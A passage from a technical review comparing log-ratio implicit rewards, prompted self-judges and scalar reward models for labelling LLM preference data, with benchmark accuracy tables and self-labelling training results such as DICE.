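Removing ties doesn't guarantee better labels either. Stranges and Yang had the model write what an answer was missing, then scored the answer by how close it was in meaning to that critique. Ties fell to 2% of pairs. A model trained on these labels won 52.0% of comparisons against its starting point, while one trained on plain scores won 50.1%, and the tests did not reach statistical significance.

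### A choice between two answers

In a pairwise prompt, the model gets both answers and picks the better one. It can compare them detail by detail, but its choice may depend on their order. Suppose the model picks A with probability 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The label from a single call would then favor whichever answer came first.

The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order the second time, and average the results, which gives A a probability of 0.55. Swapping cancels a general bias towards one position, but it doubles the number of queries. A later section covers how large this bias is in practice.

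| Signal | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio reward | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| Most likely score out of 5 | 4 | 4 | neither |
| Average over score probabilities | 4.0 | 4.2 | B |
| Choice with A first | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
| Choice with A second | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Choice averaged over both orders | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |

The format alone can therefore reverse the label. The averaged scores favour B, but the averaged choice favours A. The example gives no way to tell which label is right, and all the margins are small, so a cautious developer might drop the pair.

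The timing of the averaging also matters. If the developer records only the winner in each order, A and B win once each and the pair is a tie. Averaging the probabilities first favours A, because the model was more confident when it chose A. Wang and colleagues measured this with Llama-3.1-8B, which could choose either answer or declare a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they turned each order into a verdict before combining, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities first. Offering more options didn't help here either, as accuracy using average verdicts was 74.2% with two options and 70.0% with five.

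Pairwise labelling takes many more calls as the number of answers grows. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 calls, whereas scoring each answer once takes 16. The verdicts can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The better format depends on the model. In the same study, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench by choosing between answers and 88.0% by scoring them. Llama-3.1-8B did better by scoring answers (79.3%) than by choosing between them (74.2%). Wang and colleagues think a model needs to be fairly strong to benefit from seeing both answers. If so, a small policy that labels its own answers should probably score them one at a time.

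### The probability of "Yes"

A developer can also ask the model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the answer's score. The model only has to generate one token, and exact ties are rare. However, the score doesn't measure differences in quality between correct answers. A clear proof and a clumsy one can both score close to 1, so the format suits mathematics better than essays.

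Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced a version of this called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, answered a question and then judged whether the answer was true or false. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest models were fairly well calibrated: about 80% of the answers they gave an 80% chance of being true were correct. The models judged an answer better when they first saw several other answers they had sampled. The questions mostly had definite answers, so the result doesn't show that such probabilities measure the quality of open-ended writing.

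Later work found that the probabilities a model assigns to possible verdicts contain useful information beyond the verdict itself. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues found that using the average of the score distribution instead of the most likely score cut the mean squared error against human votes from 0.145 to 0.097. They also found that the probabilities change if the model explains itself first. With Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, a written explanation reduced the average spread of the score distribution from 10% of the scale to 6%. After an explanation, the probabilities reflect how sure the model is given that explanation, and another sampled explanation might have led to different probabilities.

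Poor calibration matters little for labelling pairs, because only the order of the scores counts. It matters more if a developer wants to keep every answer that scores above a fixed threshold. The final scores in *JudgeMoE* match human ratings fairly well, but Liu, James and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the underlying token probabilities are calibrated.

### Untrained judges, fine-tuned judges and verifiers

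Papers compare the log-ratio with judges with very different training. An *untrained judge*, such as the one Chen and colleagues used, is a general chat model with a judging prompt. It may have had plenty of other training, but none specifically for judging.

A *fine-tuned judge* is a model trained on examples of judging, such as the 1,630 that Yuan and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues tested one, Prometheus-2-7B. With averaged scores and no explanation, it reached 75.2% on RewardBench, while the general-purpose Mistral-7B reached 72.1%. But its accuracy depended heavily on the format. When choosing between two MT-Bench answers, it scored 75.4% with an explanation and 33.4% without one, well below chance. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell less, from 73.5% to 65.5%. Fine-tuning may have taught Prometheus a particular format as well as how to judge.

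A *generative verifier* learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect. It outputs "Yes" or "No", sometimes after written reasoning, and its score is the probability of "Yes". The score resembles P(True), but because the verifier learns from outside labels, it is closer in that respect to a scalar reward model than to a policy that judges itself without such training. If a verifier outperforms the log-ratio, the reason may be its labels rather than its verbal judgement.

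### Written reasoning before the verdict

Asking the model for an analysis before its verdict lets it check a calculation or trace code, but makes judging much slower. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that written evaluations averaged 580 to 720 generated tokens, while a verdict alone takes only a few.

The evidence on whether explanations improve accuracy is mixed. When Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation, averaged scores became less accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. But an explanation helped the smaller models when they chose between two answers, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 68.6% to 74.2% in that format.

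Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found large gains with Qwen3 models, which have a built-in reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. They tested every RewardBench pair in both orders. The 4-billion-parameter model had these accuracies:

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
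| With a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.2–1.3 |
| With seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 7.2–9.0 |
| Reasoning mode | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5–2.5 |

Reasoning mode helped most on the Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, and on Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle. The smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even in reasoning mode.

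*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning again helped most in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes hurt. In some failures, the model's reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations.

The type of task can't fully explain why these results differ from those of Wang and colleagues, because writing an explanation also hurt Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the Reasoning category, where averaged scores fell from 81.9% to 70.2%. The results more likely differ because Qwen3 had been trained to reason at length, while Llama-3.1-8B wrote a brief comment and then gave a score to match. Writing an explanation can also hurt averaged scores more, because it removes the spread they depend on.

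Explanations can also make verdicts more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On hard pairs, Qwen3-30B's results got 52% worse, while a few strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed stable or improved. However, a consistent judge can still be inaccurate if it makes the same mistake every time.

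Yuan, Liang and colleagues ran the most closely matched comparison. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same dataset of judging examples and gave both the same rubrics. One copy was trained to give a verdict directly and the other to write an evaluation first. With one verdict per pair, the direct judge was more accurate on three of four test sets and less accurate on the fourth, Chat Hard (67.2% against 69.8%).

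With a majority vote over five samples, the written evaluations beat the direct judge on three of the four sets, including Chat Hard, where they scored 70.5% against 67.4%. Sampling a direct verdict five times adds little there, while separate evaluations can cover different points. The gains required five evaluations of several hundred tokens each, and the direct judge led by more than five points on Focus, a test of picking out good, on-topic answers.

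### Rubrics and the editable criterion

A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for the verdict. Processing the extra prompt text takes little compute, but the rubric steers the model away from anything that isn't on the list. In the tests by Jayarao and colleagues, a rubric improved safety judgements more than reasoning mode, raising the 4-billion-parameter model from 84.2% to 95.3%. The safety rubrics stated what a correct refusal contains and penalised refusals of harmless requests. A model can't work out such a policy just by thinking longer about which answer is "better". In mathematics and code, where the hard part is checking the work, the rubric added only 1.5 points. The smallest model got worse on safety with a rubric, falling from 47.8% to 44.0%, so the model has to be capable enough to apply the criteria.

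The criterion is written in the prompt, so a developer can change it without retraining the model. Yuan, Liang and colleagues tested how strongly such edits affect a judge that reasons in internal vectors instead of written text. They took 398 pairs from RewardBench and changed one criterion in each rubric to favour a chosen answer. For a question about who created Superman, for example, they replaced a criterion asking for concision with one asking for enriching detail. On average, the edits raised the log-odds of the chosen answer by 4.58, which corresponds to multiplying its odds by almost 100. Paraphrasing a criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect. The judge had been trained on rubrics, so a model without that training may respond less strongly.

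The log-ratio has no such control. For answers A and B, a rubric that rewards brevity would probably favour B, which has only 10 tokens, and one that asks for a full explanation would probably favour A. The log-ratio of the same two models favours A regardless of the rubric. Adding instructions to the prompt can change the log-ratio, as in *Dr. SoW*, but it still measures how much training changed the answer's probability under those instructions, not whether the answer meets them.

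A judge can also give reasons, which helps people find mistakes. If it says that a program fails on empty input, someone can run the program and check. The log-ratio gives only a number for each token. But the stated reasons may not be what caused the verdict. An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, and one written before may leave out something that did. Jayarao and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that 90% of people thought one of the answers was better. Even in reasoning mode, the 4-billion-parameter model was only 92% consistent in that test. If an evaluation swayed by that sentence discussed only accuracy, a reader could miss the real cause of the verdict.

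A model can also easily write plausible evaluations without access to the judgement. As a control, Yuan, Liang and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct written evaluations from the judging prompt alone. Its text overlapped heavily with the originals, scoring 63 out of 100 on a measure of shared wording, but it scored only 40 out of 100 on whether each criterion was met, partly met or not met. A more informative test of whether a stated reason matters is to change the relevant criterion or the relevant part of the answer and see whether the verdict changes.

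## Accuracy on reward benchmarks, by method and model size

A reward benchmark is a set of prompts and answers with checked labels, so researchers can compare many models and scoring methods on the same data. The results depend heavily on where the worse answers come from.

### How the benchmarks build their pairs

*RewardBench* mostly pairs answers from different sources. Its four main categories contain 2,985 pairs, slightly more than the version that *Dr. SoW* used:

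- Chat (358 pairs) sets a strong model's answer against a weak model's, for example GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs) contains answers with similar ratings, along with trick pairs in which the worse answer looks good but responds to a slightly different instruction.
- Safety (740 pairs) rewards refusals of dangerous requests and helpful replies to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
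- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against code with a bug, and human-written mathematics solutions against wrong ones from a language model.

A signal can get many of these pairs right just by recognising the stronger source. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this shortcut in *RM-Bench* by having GPT-4o write both answers to most prompts. For the dangerous requests, about a fifth of the total, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. For chat, they inserted a factual error into one answer, such as changing "superposition" to "entanglement" in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat.

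Every answer in RM-Bench also comes in short, detailed, and detailed Markdown-formatted versions, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The better answer is more elaborate in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal comparisons, and the worse answer is more elaborate in Hard comparisons. A signal that always picks the more elaborate answer, and picks at random when the styles match, would get 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard.

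*RewardBench 2* (2025) usually offers four answers per prompt, only one of them correct, which lowers the chance level to 25%.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a signal can identify which answer suits a particular request. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers that differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. Language models wrote a prompt to match each answer, and every prompt also has two paraphrases. In one item, a user preparing legal documents wants a precise definition of armed robbery, while another has to explain it to teenagers. Zhou and Li removed wrong solutions from the mathematics and code items, so even the Reasoning category measures fit to the request rather than correctness.

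| Benchmark | What makes an answer correct | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Better source, no bug, or the right choice between refusing and helping | 50% |
| RM-Bench | No factual error, passing tests, or the right choice between refusing and helping | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | The one correct answer among four | 25% |
| RMGAP | The answer whose style matches the prompt | 50% on pairs, 25% for the best of four |

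### RewardBench in 2024

RewardBench has the widest set of log-ratio scores across model sizes. They come mainly from the Tulu 2 family, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 2, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 chat models. The averages below weight the four main categories equally. The published overall score adds a fifth category, for which several judges have no result.

| Signal | Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
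|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Qwen1.5 0.5B | 35.5% | 62.9% | 66.1% | 59.8% | 56.1% |
| Log-ratio | Qwen1.5 1.8B | 56.1% | 60.3% | 53.6% | 77.9% | 62.0% |
| Log-ratio | Qwen1.5 4B | 38.8% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.9% | 57.6% |
| Log-ratio | Qwen1.5 7B | 53.6% | 69.1% | 74.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Log-ratio | Qwen1.5 14B | 57.3% | 70.2% | 76.3% | 89.6% | 73.4% |
| Log-ratio | Qwen1.5 72B | 62.3% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 85.5% | 71.5% |
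| Log-ratio | Tulu 2 7B | 97.5% | 56.1% | 73.3% | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| Log-ratio | Tulu 2 13B | 95.8% | 58.3% | 78.2% | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| Log-ratio | Tulu 2 70B | 97.5% | 60.5% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 79.0% |
| Prompted judge | Llama 3 8B | 85.5% | 41.6% | 67.5% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Prompted judge | Llama 3 70B | 97.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| Prompted judge | GPT-4o | 96.6% | 70.4% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
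| Prompted judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.3% | 80.6% | 87.5% | 92.0% | 88.1% |
| Scalar | RM-Gemma 2B | 94.4% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 76.4% | 63.9% |
| Scalar | RM-Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 49.8% | 52.7% | 73.6% | 68.3% |
| Scalar | ArmoRM 8B | 96.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 90.8% |
| Scalar | Starling-RM 34B | 96.9% | 57.2% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |

The ranking of the methods varies by category. On Chat, the log-ratio of the smallest Tulu model does as well as GPT-4o's judgement or the best scalar model. On Chat Hard, Tulu 2 is only slightly above chance. In one group of trick pairs in Chat Hard, the log-ratio of the 13B model picks the right answer 25% of the time.

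Qwen1.5 has the opposite profile, with good results on Chat Hard and poor ones on Chat, the easiest category. The reference model is a likely reason. Qwen's developers said they had used DPO but did not document the checkpoint where it began, so the evaluation may have used the wrong reference. When the RewardBench team deliberately used a similar but wrong reference with other models, accuracy fell to about chance. When they tested Qwen1.5 with no reference, accuracy rose by 25 to 36 points on Chat but fell by about 30 on Chat Hard. The Qwen1.5 results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of model size.

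Removing the reference model from the log-ratio lowered the accuracy of the 7B and 13B Tulu 2 models on Safety by 32 and 37 points, but raised it on Reasoning by 6 and 2 points. Reasoning covers code and mathematics, so on those tasks the policy's likelihood alone ranked answers at least as well as the log-ratio did.

Training data also affects the Safety score. Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, yet their log-ratios score 74.3% and 61.0%, a larger gap than the one between Tulu 2 7B and Tulu 2 70B. The Safety average can also obscure a general preference for refusals. On one set of prompts, the log-ratio of Qwen1.5 14B was right on 81% of the requests that called for a refusal but only 42% of the harmless ones, compared with 86% and 90% for Tulu 2 70B.

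The log-ratio does badly on the fifth category, Prior Sets, which consists of older collections of human preferences. Tulu 2 scores between 47.7% and 52.8%, while good scalar models reach about 75%. Some scalar models had the advantage of training on portions of the same collections, but the Starling models did not and still scored 68% to 71%. Human annotators disagree so often on such data that accuracy is limited to around 60% to 70% on some of it. Even so, the log-ratio's near-chance result suggests that its good scores on Chat come partly from the large differences between the answers in that category.

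The judges in this table are old. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 4B judge from the previous section averages about 90% over the same four categories, close to ArmoRM, the best scalar model in the table. RewardBench is now too easy to tell good judges apart, and newer models may have seen some of its public pairs in training.

### Log-ratio and scalar models trained on the same data

The best models of each type on RewardBench had very different training. Liu and colleagues made a closer comparison with models from the Tulu 2.5 series, all with 13 billion parameters. For each of four preference datasets, they took a scalar model and a DPO model trained on that dataset and tested both on RM-Bench. The log-ratio won all four times:

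| Training data | Scalar model | Log-ratio | Policy likelihood without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

Most of the log-ratios' lead over the scalar models comes from chat, where the log-ratios average 64.0% over the four datasets and the scalar models average 53.6%. On safety, the log-ratios average 70.4% and the scalar models 68.2%. In mathematics and code, both signals are within three points of chance.

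The log-ratio is much less accurate without its reference model. Liu and colleagues suggest on this basis that the reference explains the log-ratio's advantage, but the drop in accuracy doesn't explain why a scalar model, which has no reference, does worse on the same data.

These scalar models were also weak. The best scalar model on RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 70.1%, while the best log-ratio, from SOLAR 10.7B, averages 64.8%. The comparison with the weaker models supports using the log-ratio over a scalar model when a developer has one of these older datasets and a 13B model, but it is little evidence for that choice when the developer can download a strong scalar model.

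Style affects both signals, and the direction of the effect depends on the training. Skywork favours elaborate answers, scoring 89.0% on Easy comparisons and 46.6% on Hard ones. The log-ratio of Tulu 2 13B also favours them, scoring 86.9% and 37.7%. The log-ratio of the model trained on HH-RLHF favours less elaborate answers, scoring 53.6% on Easy and 69.6% on Hard. An average near 60% can therefore come from a fair ability to judge content, or from some ability combined with a strong preference for one style.

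### RMGAP in 2026

RMGAP, published in May 2026, includes all three kinds of signal, and its result is the opposite of RM-Bench's. The scalar version of Tulu 3 8B scores seven points higher on pairs than the log-ratio of the DPO version, and stronger scalar models lead by more.

| Signal | Model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | All pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Tulu 3 8B DPO | 56.4% | 56.0% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 31.1% |
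| Log-ratio | Zephyr 7B beta | 55.6% | 54.2% | 53.4% | 54.8% | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| Probability of "Yes" | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.9% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Probability of "Yes" | Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 62.8% | 63.0% | 71.4% | 67.1% | 44.3% |
| Ranking of all four | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 24.9% |
| Ranking of all four | Qwen3 8B | 58.2% | 52.1% | 61.4% | 59.8% | 57.8% | 33.7% |
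| Ranking of all four | Qwen3 235B | 72.2% | 65.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Ranking of all four | DeepSeek-V3.2 685B | 69.6% | 64.9% | 67.1% | 69.8% | 67.8% | 46.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.6% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | Qwen3 8B | 51.0% | 33.4% | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.0% | 21.6% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | Qwen3 235B | 63.6% | 51.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% | 58.1% | 34.6% |
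| Score from 1 to 10 | DeepSeek-V3.2 685B | 59.3% | 43.0% | 47.1% | 60.7% | 52.5% | 29.2% |
| Scalar | Tulu 3 8B RM | 65.1% | 62.4% | 59.2% | 63.9% | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Scalar | Skywork-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 65.7% | 63.8% | 71.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Scalar | Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 70.0% | 49.2% |

Zhou and Li call the "Yes" format a verifier, but they used ordinary chat models with a prompt, so it belongs with the untrained judges. Accuracy with scores from 1 to 10 falls below chance because a pair counts as correct only if the matching answer gets a strictly higher score. Ties therefore count as errors, and small models produce many of them. As a result, these figures understate how well the judges rank the pairs to which they give different scores.

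The two log-ratios do little better than a signal that ignores the prompt. Each of the four answers is correct for one group of prompts, so a signal that always ranked them in the same order would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best answer 25% of the time.

Zhou and Li also checked whether a signal ranks the four answers identically under all three phrasings of a prompt. The two DPO models did so in 56% and 59% of cases, about as often as the best scalar model on pairs (58%). Since their accuracy is low, this consistency suggests that their log-ratios mostly reflect a fixed preference for certain answers. The large judges are more accurate but less consistent. When Qwen3 235B ranks all four answers at once, it is almost as accurate as the best scalar model, but its ranking stays the same across phrasings in only 16% of cases.

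The subtraction in the log-ratio may be part of the problem. An answer that suits the prompt is more probable under both the policy and the reference model, so much of the information about fit cancels out. In the same paper, a score based only on the likelihood of Qwen2.5 7B, weighted heavily towards the opening tokens, got 61.3% of pairs right, which fits this explanation. The models differ, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

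The results on RM-Bench and RMGAP conflict partly because the benchmarks measure different abilities. RM-Bench tests whether a model can identify the correct or safe answer, which general preference training can teach. RMGAP tests whether it can pick which of four acceptable answers fits a stated need, so a general preference is of little use. The comparisons also differ in how closely the models' training matches. The Tulu 2.5 models were trained on the same datasets, while Zhou and Li say only that their two Tulu 3 models share a backbone. Neither paper shows that one signal is generally better than the other.

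### Prompted judges by size

Despite its title, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, do not use the log-ratio. Their "implicit" preference is the probability of "Yes", as in the previous section, and they tested it on RewardBench with small chat models:

| Model | Chat | Code | Safety | Mathematics | Average | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4% | 52.8% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
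| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 98.2% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.6% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 55.0% | 69.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.9% | 80.6% | 86.1% | 46.3% | 68.5% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3% | 83.1% | 93.2% | 56.2% | 77.7% | 84.9% |

The paper concludes that larger models consistently do better, but the 8B Llama has a lower average than the 1B. This is due to the mathematics scores, and without them accuracy rises with size in both families. The mathematics scores also look suspect. Llama 3.2 3B gets 98% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs right but only 49% of RM-Bench's, and Mistral 7B drops from 96% to 52%. In RewardBench, a human wrote the correct solution and a model wrote the wrong one, so the model being tested can get nearly every pair right by favouring the style of the human solutions.

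Two choices in the set-up may have raised the scores. Garg and colleagues picked their prompts by testing candidates with the 1B Llama on a sample of RewardBench, so the selection favours that model in particular. They also wrote a different prompt for each category, and the safety prompts mention refusals. A developer labelling answers from mixed categories would first have to classify the prompts that produced them.

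The same paper compares the "Yes" probability with scores from 1 to 5, the format that Yuan and colleagues used for self-rewarding training. With the small models, those scores reached only 17% to 50% accuracy. The results far below chance again come largely from ties, which the paper reports as common. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy was 82.6% for the "Yes" probability, 80.9% for a direct choice between the answers, and 54.4% for the scores.

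*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers much newer models and a far wider range of sizes. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, with labels based on detailed rubrics and human checks. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

| Size | Qwen3 as prompted judge | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 55.4% | |
| 1.7B to 1.8B | 67.7% | 62.6% (InternLM2) |
| 3B to 4B | 74.9% | 71.4% (Skywork-V2 on Llama 3.2) |
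| 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% (Skywork-V2 on Qwen3) |
| 14B | 77.8% | |
| 30B | 79.3% | |
| 235B | 81.5% | |

Accuracy rises by almost 20 points from 0.6B to 4B and by less than 7 from 4B to 235B. Claude Opus 4.7 reaches 86.9% and GPT-5.5 reaches 83.7%, well above every scalar model tested. Huang and colleagues think scalar models do worse here than on general benchmarks because they were trained on general preference data, which carries over poorly to law.

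The scores may be closer to the highest achievable accuracy than they look, because people who rechecked a 5% sample of the pairs without seeing the labels agreed with each other only about 79% of the time.

### Size trends for each signal

Within the families tested at several sizes, accuracy improves more with model size for self-judgement than for the log-ratio. On RewardBench, Llama 3's judgements improve by 11 points from 8B to 70B, while Tulu 2's log-ratio improves by 4 points from 7B to 70B. Most of Tulu 2's gain is in Safety. On RMGAP, Qwen3 improves by 12 or 13 points from 8B to 235B, depending on the format.

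Increasing model size improves the log-ratio's accuracy even less when the training is weak. Contextual AI made its Archangel models by applying DPO to several sizes of two older base models, Pythia and the first Llama. The Pythia versions' log-ratios average between 49% and 52% across RewardBench's four categories at every size from 1.4B to 12B. The Llama versions' averages rise from 51% at 7B to 57% at 30B. A developer with an inaccurate log-ratio would probably gain more from better preference data, or from the correct reference checkpoint, than from a larger model.

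Scalar models show no simple trend with size either. In the legal test, Skywork-V2 does slightly worse on an 8B Llama than on a 3B Llama, but the Qwen3 8B version scores seven points higher than both. On RM-Bench, though, a 70B scalar model trained on UltraFeedback scores 62.8%, compared with 47.8% for its 13B counterpart.

These trends can't show at what size self-judgement overtakes the log-ratio, because the families differ in far more than size. None of these benchmarks measures both signals at several sizes of one family. RewardBench gives log-ratios for Tulu 2 and Qwen1.5 but prompted judgements for Llama 3. The closest comparison is in RMGAP, between Tulu 3 8B DPO and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which share a base model. Tulu's log-ratio gets 55.4% of pairs right, while Llama gets 50.1% when it ranks the answers and 30.0% when it scores them. But the two models were trained differently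 from that base, and RMGAP doesn't report results for Llama using the probability of "Yes", the format that worked best for other small models. Two papers, one by Zhou, Guo and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues, did score single models both ways, as the next section describes.

For frontier models, there is evidence only on verbal judgement. Anyone with access to Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 can ask it to judge answers, but computing its log-ratio requires checkpoints and token probabilities that the developers don't publish. The largest model with a log-ratio result in these benchmarks is a 72B model of the Qwen1.5 generation, and even RMGAP in 2026 uses two models from 2023 and 2024. Frontier developers have the necessary checkpoints and could run the comparison. Until someone publishes such a test, there is no log-ratio accuracy to compare with the best legal judge's 87%.

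### From benchmark accuracy to a better trained model

For training, accuracy matters only if more accurate labels produce a better policy. The link is weaker than benchmark rankings suggest. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), compared reward benchmarks with the results of preference training. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. PPE uses 18,593 prompts and includes both questions with checkable answers and human preferences from a diverse group of people.

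Liu and colleagues also found a weak link with RewardBench. They compared the benchmark accuracy of four 13B reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series with the mathematics, code and safety results of the policies that the series' developers had trained with them. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, and neither was statistically significant.

The answer also depends on how the developer uses the scores. *RewardBench 2* reports results for nine strong reward models, both in best-of-N, where the reward model picks the best of several sampled answers, and in training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Across these models, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N performance works out at about 0.9 for PPE's human preference set, 0.7 for RewardBench 2, and 0.5 for both RewardBench and RM-Bench. With so few models, the weakest one has a large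 influence, and the figure for RewardBench 2 drops to about 0.35 without it.

Policies trained with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, although their reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%. The best policy came from a reward model with 55.5% accuracy. Above some level, further gains in benchmark accuracy seem to add little to PPO training. *RewardBench 2* also reports that a reward model works better in training when it comes from the same line of models as the policy. Labels from the policy itself, whether from the log-ratio or self-judgement, automatically meet that condition.

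Best-of-N resembles self-labelling more closely, because developers often sample several answers and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest. Garg and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B. They sampled four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, labelled them in three ways and trained the model with DPO. Its average score on five tests was 50.8 before training. The average rose to 54.4 with labels from the model's own "Yes" probabilities and to 53.1 with labels from a Skywork scalar model, but fell to 48.0 with labels from the model's own scores out of 5.

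The scalar model was far more accurate on RewardBench's code pairs (92% against 71% for Mistral's "Yes" probability), but its labels did not produce a better model. The scores out of 5, by far the least accurate labels, did make the model worse. The experiment used one random seed and 500 questions per test, so the 1.3-point difference between the two better methods could easily be noise. With Llama 3.2 1B, their order reversed, at 13.2 for the model's own "Yes" probabilities and 14.9 for the scalar model.

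## One model scored both ways

The reward benchmarks mostly compare log-ratios and verbal judgements from different models. Four papers from 2024 and 2025 compared them in training experiments using the same model for both. Each team started from one model, labelled its answers with the log-ratio in one run and with self-judgement in another, and compared the trained models. The log-ratio run did better in all four papers. However, the models all had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the teams did not always give the two runs the same help.

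### DICE

Chen and colleagues call their method DICE, for self-alignment with DPO implicit rewards. It starts from a model that has already been through DPO. Each further round then has four steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. A program computes each answer's log-ratio, subtracts a penalty for length, and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.
3. The program mixes these pairs with some of the original preference pairs from the first DPO training.
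4. DPO trains the policy on the mixture.

The reference model in step 2 is the policy from one round earlier or, in the first round, the checkpoint from before DPO. The score is

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta_\pi(y) - \alpha\,\lvert y \rvert$$

where $\Delta_\pi(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio, as in the derivation above, and $\lvert y \rvert$ is the number of characters in the answer. A search picks the $\alpha$ that brings the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers closest together, which requires no labels. With Zephyr-7B, the preferred answers were 1,031 characters longer on average without the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.023$ they were 21 characters shorter.

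Replay, which mixes in old pairs, is meant to keep the policy from forgetting what it learned in the first DPO training. Replayed pairs made up half of the data for Zephyr and a tenth for the other model, Llama-3-8B-DPO. The pairs come from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, though Chen and colleagues describe them as human preference data.

In the self-judgement run, the same models used the prompt from Yuan and colleagues to write a short justification and then score their own answers from 0 to 5. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard.

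| Labels | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 10.2 | 18.2 | 22.3 |
| Self-judgement, round 1 | 15.4 | 14.0 | 20.3 | 26.5 |
| Self-judgement, round 2 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 21.8 | 28.0 |
| Log-ratio, round 1 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 25.1 | 33.5 |
| Log-ratio, round 2 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.6 | 39.1 |

For Llama 3, two more rounds of DPO on the original pairs, with an updated reference model, scored 22.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Training on labels from the model's own verbal judgement did not score higher.

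### Whether the two runs got the same help

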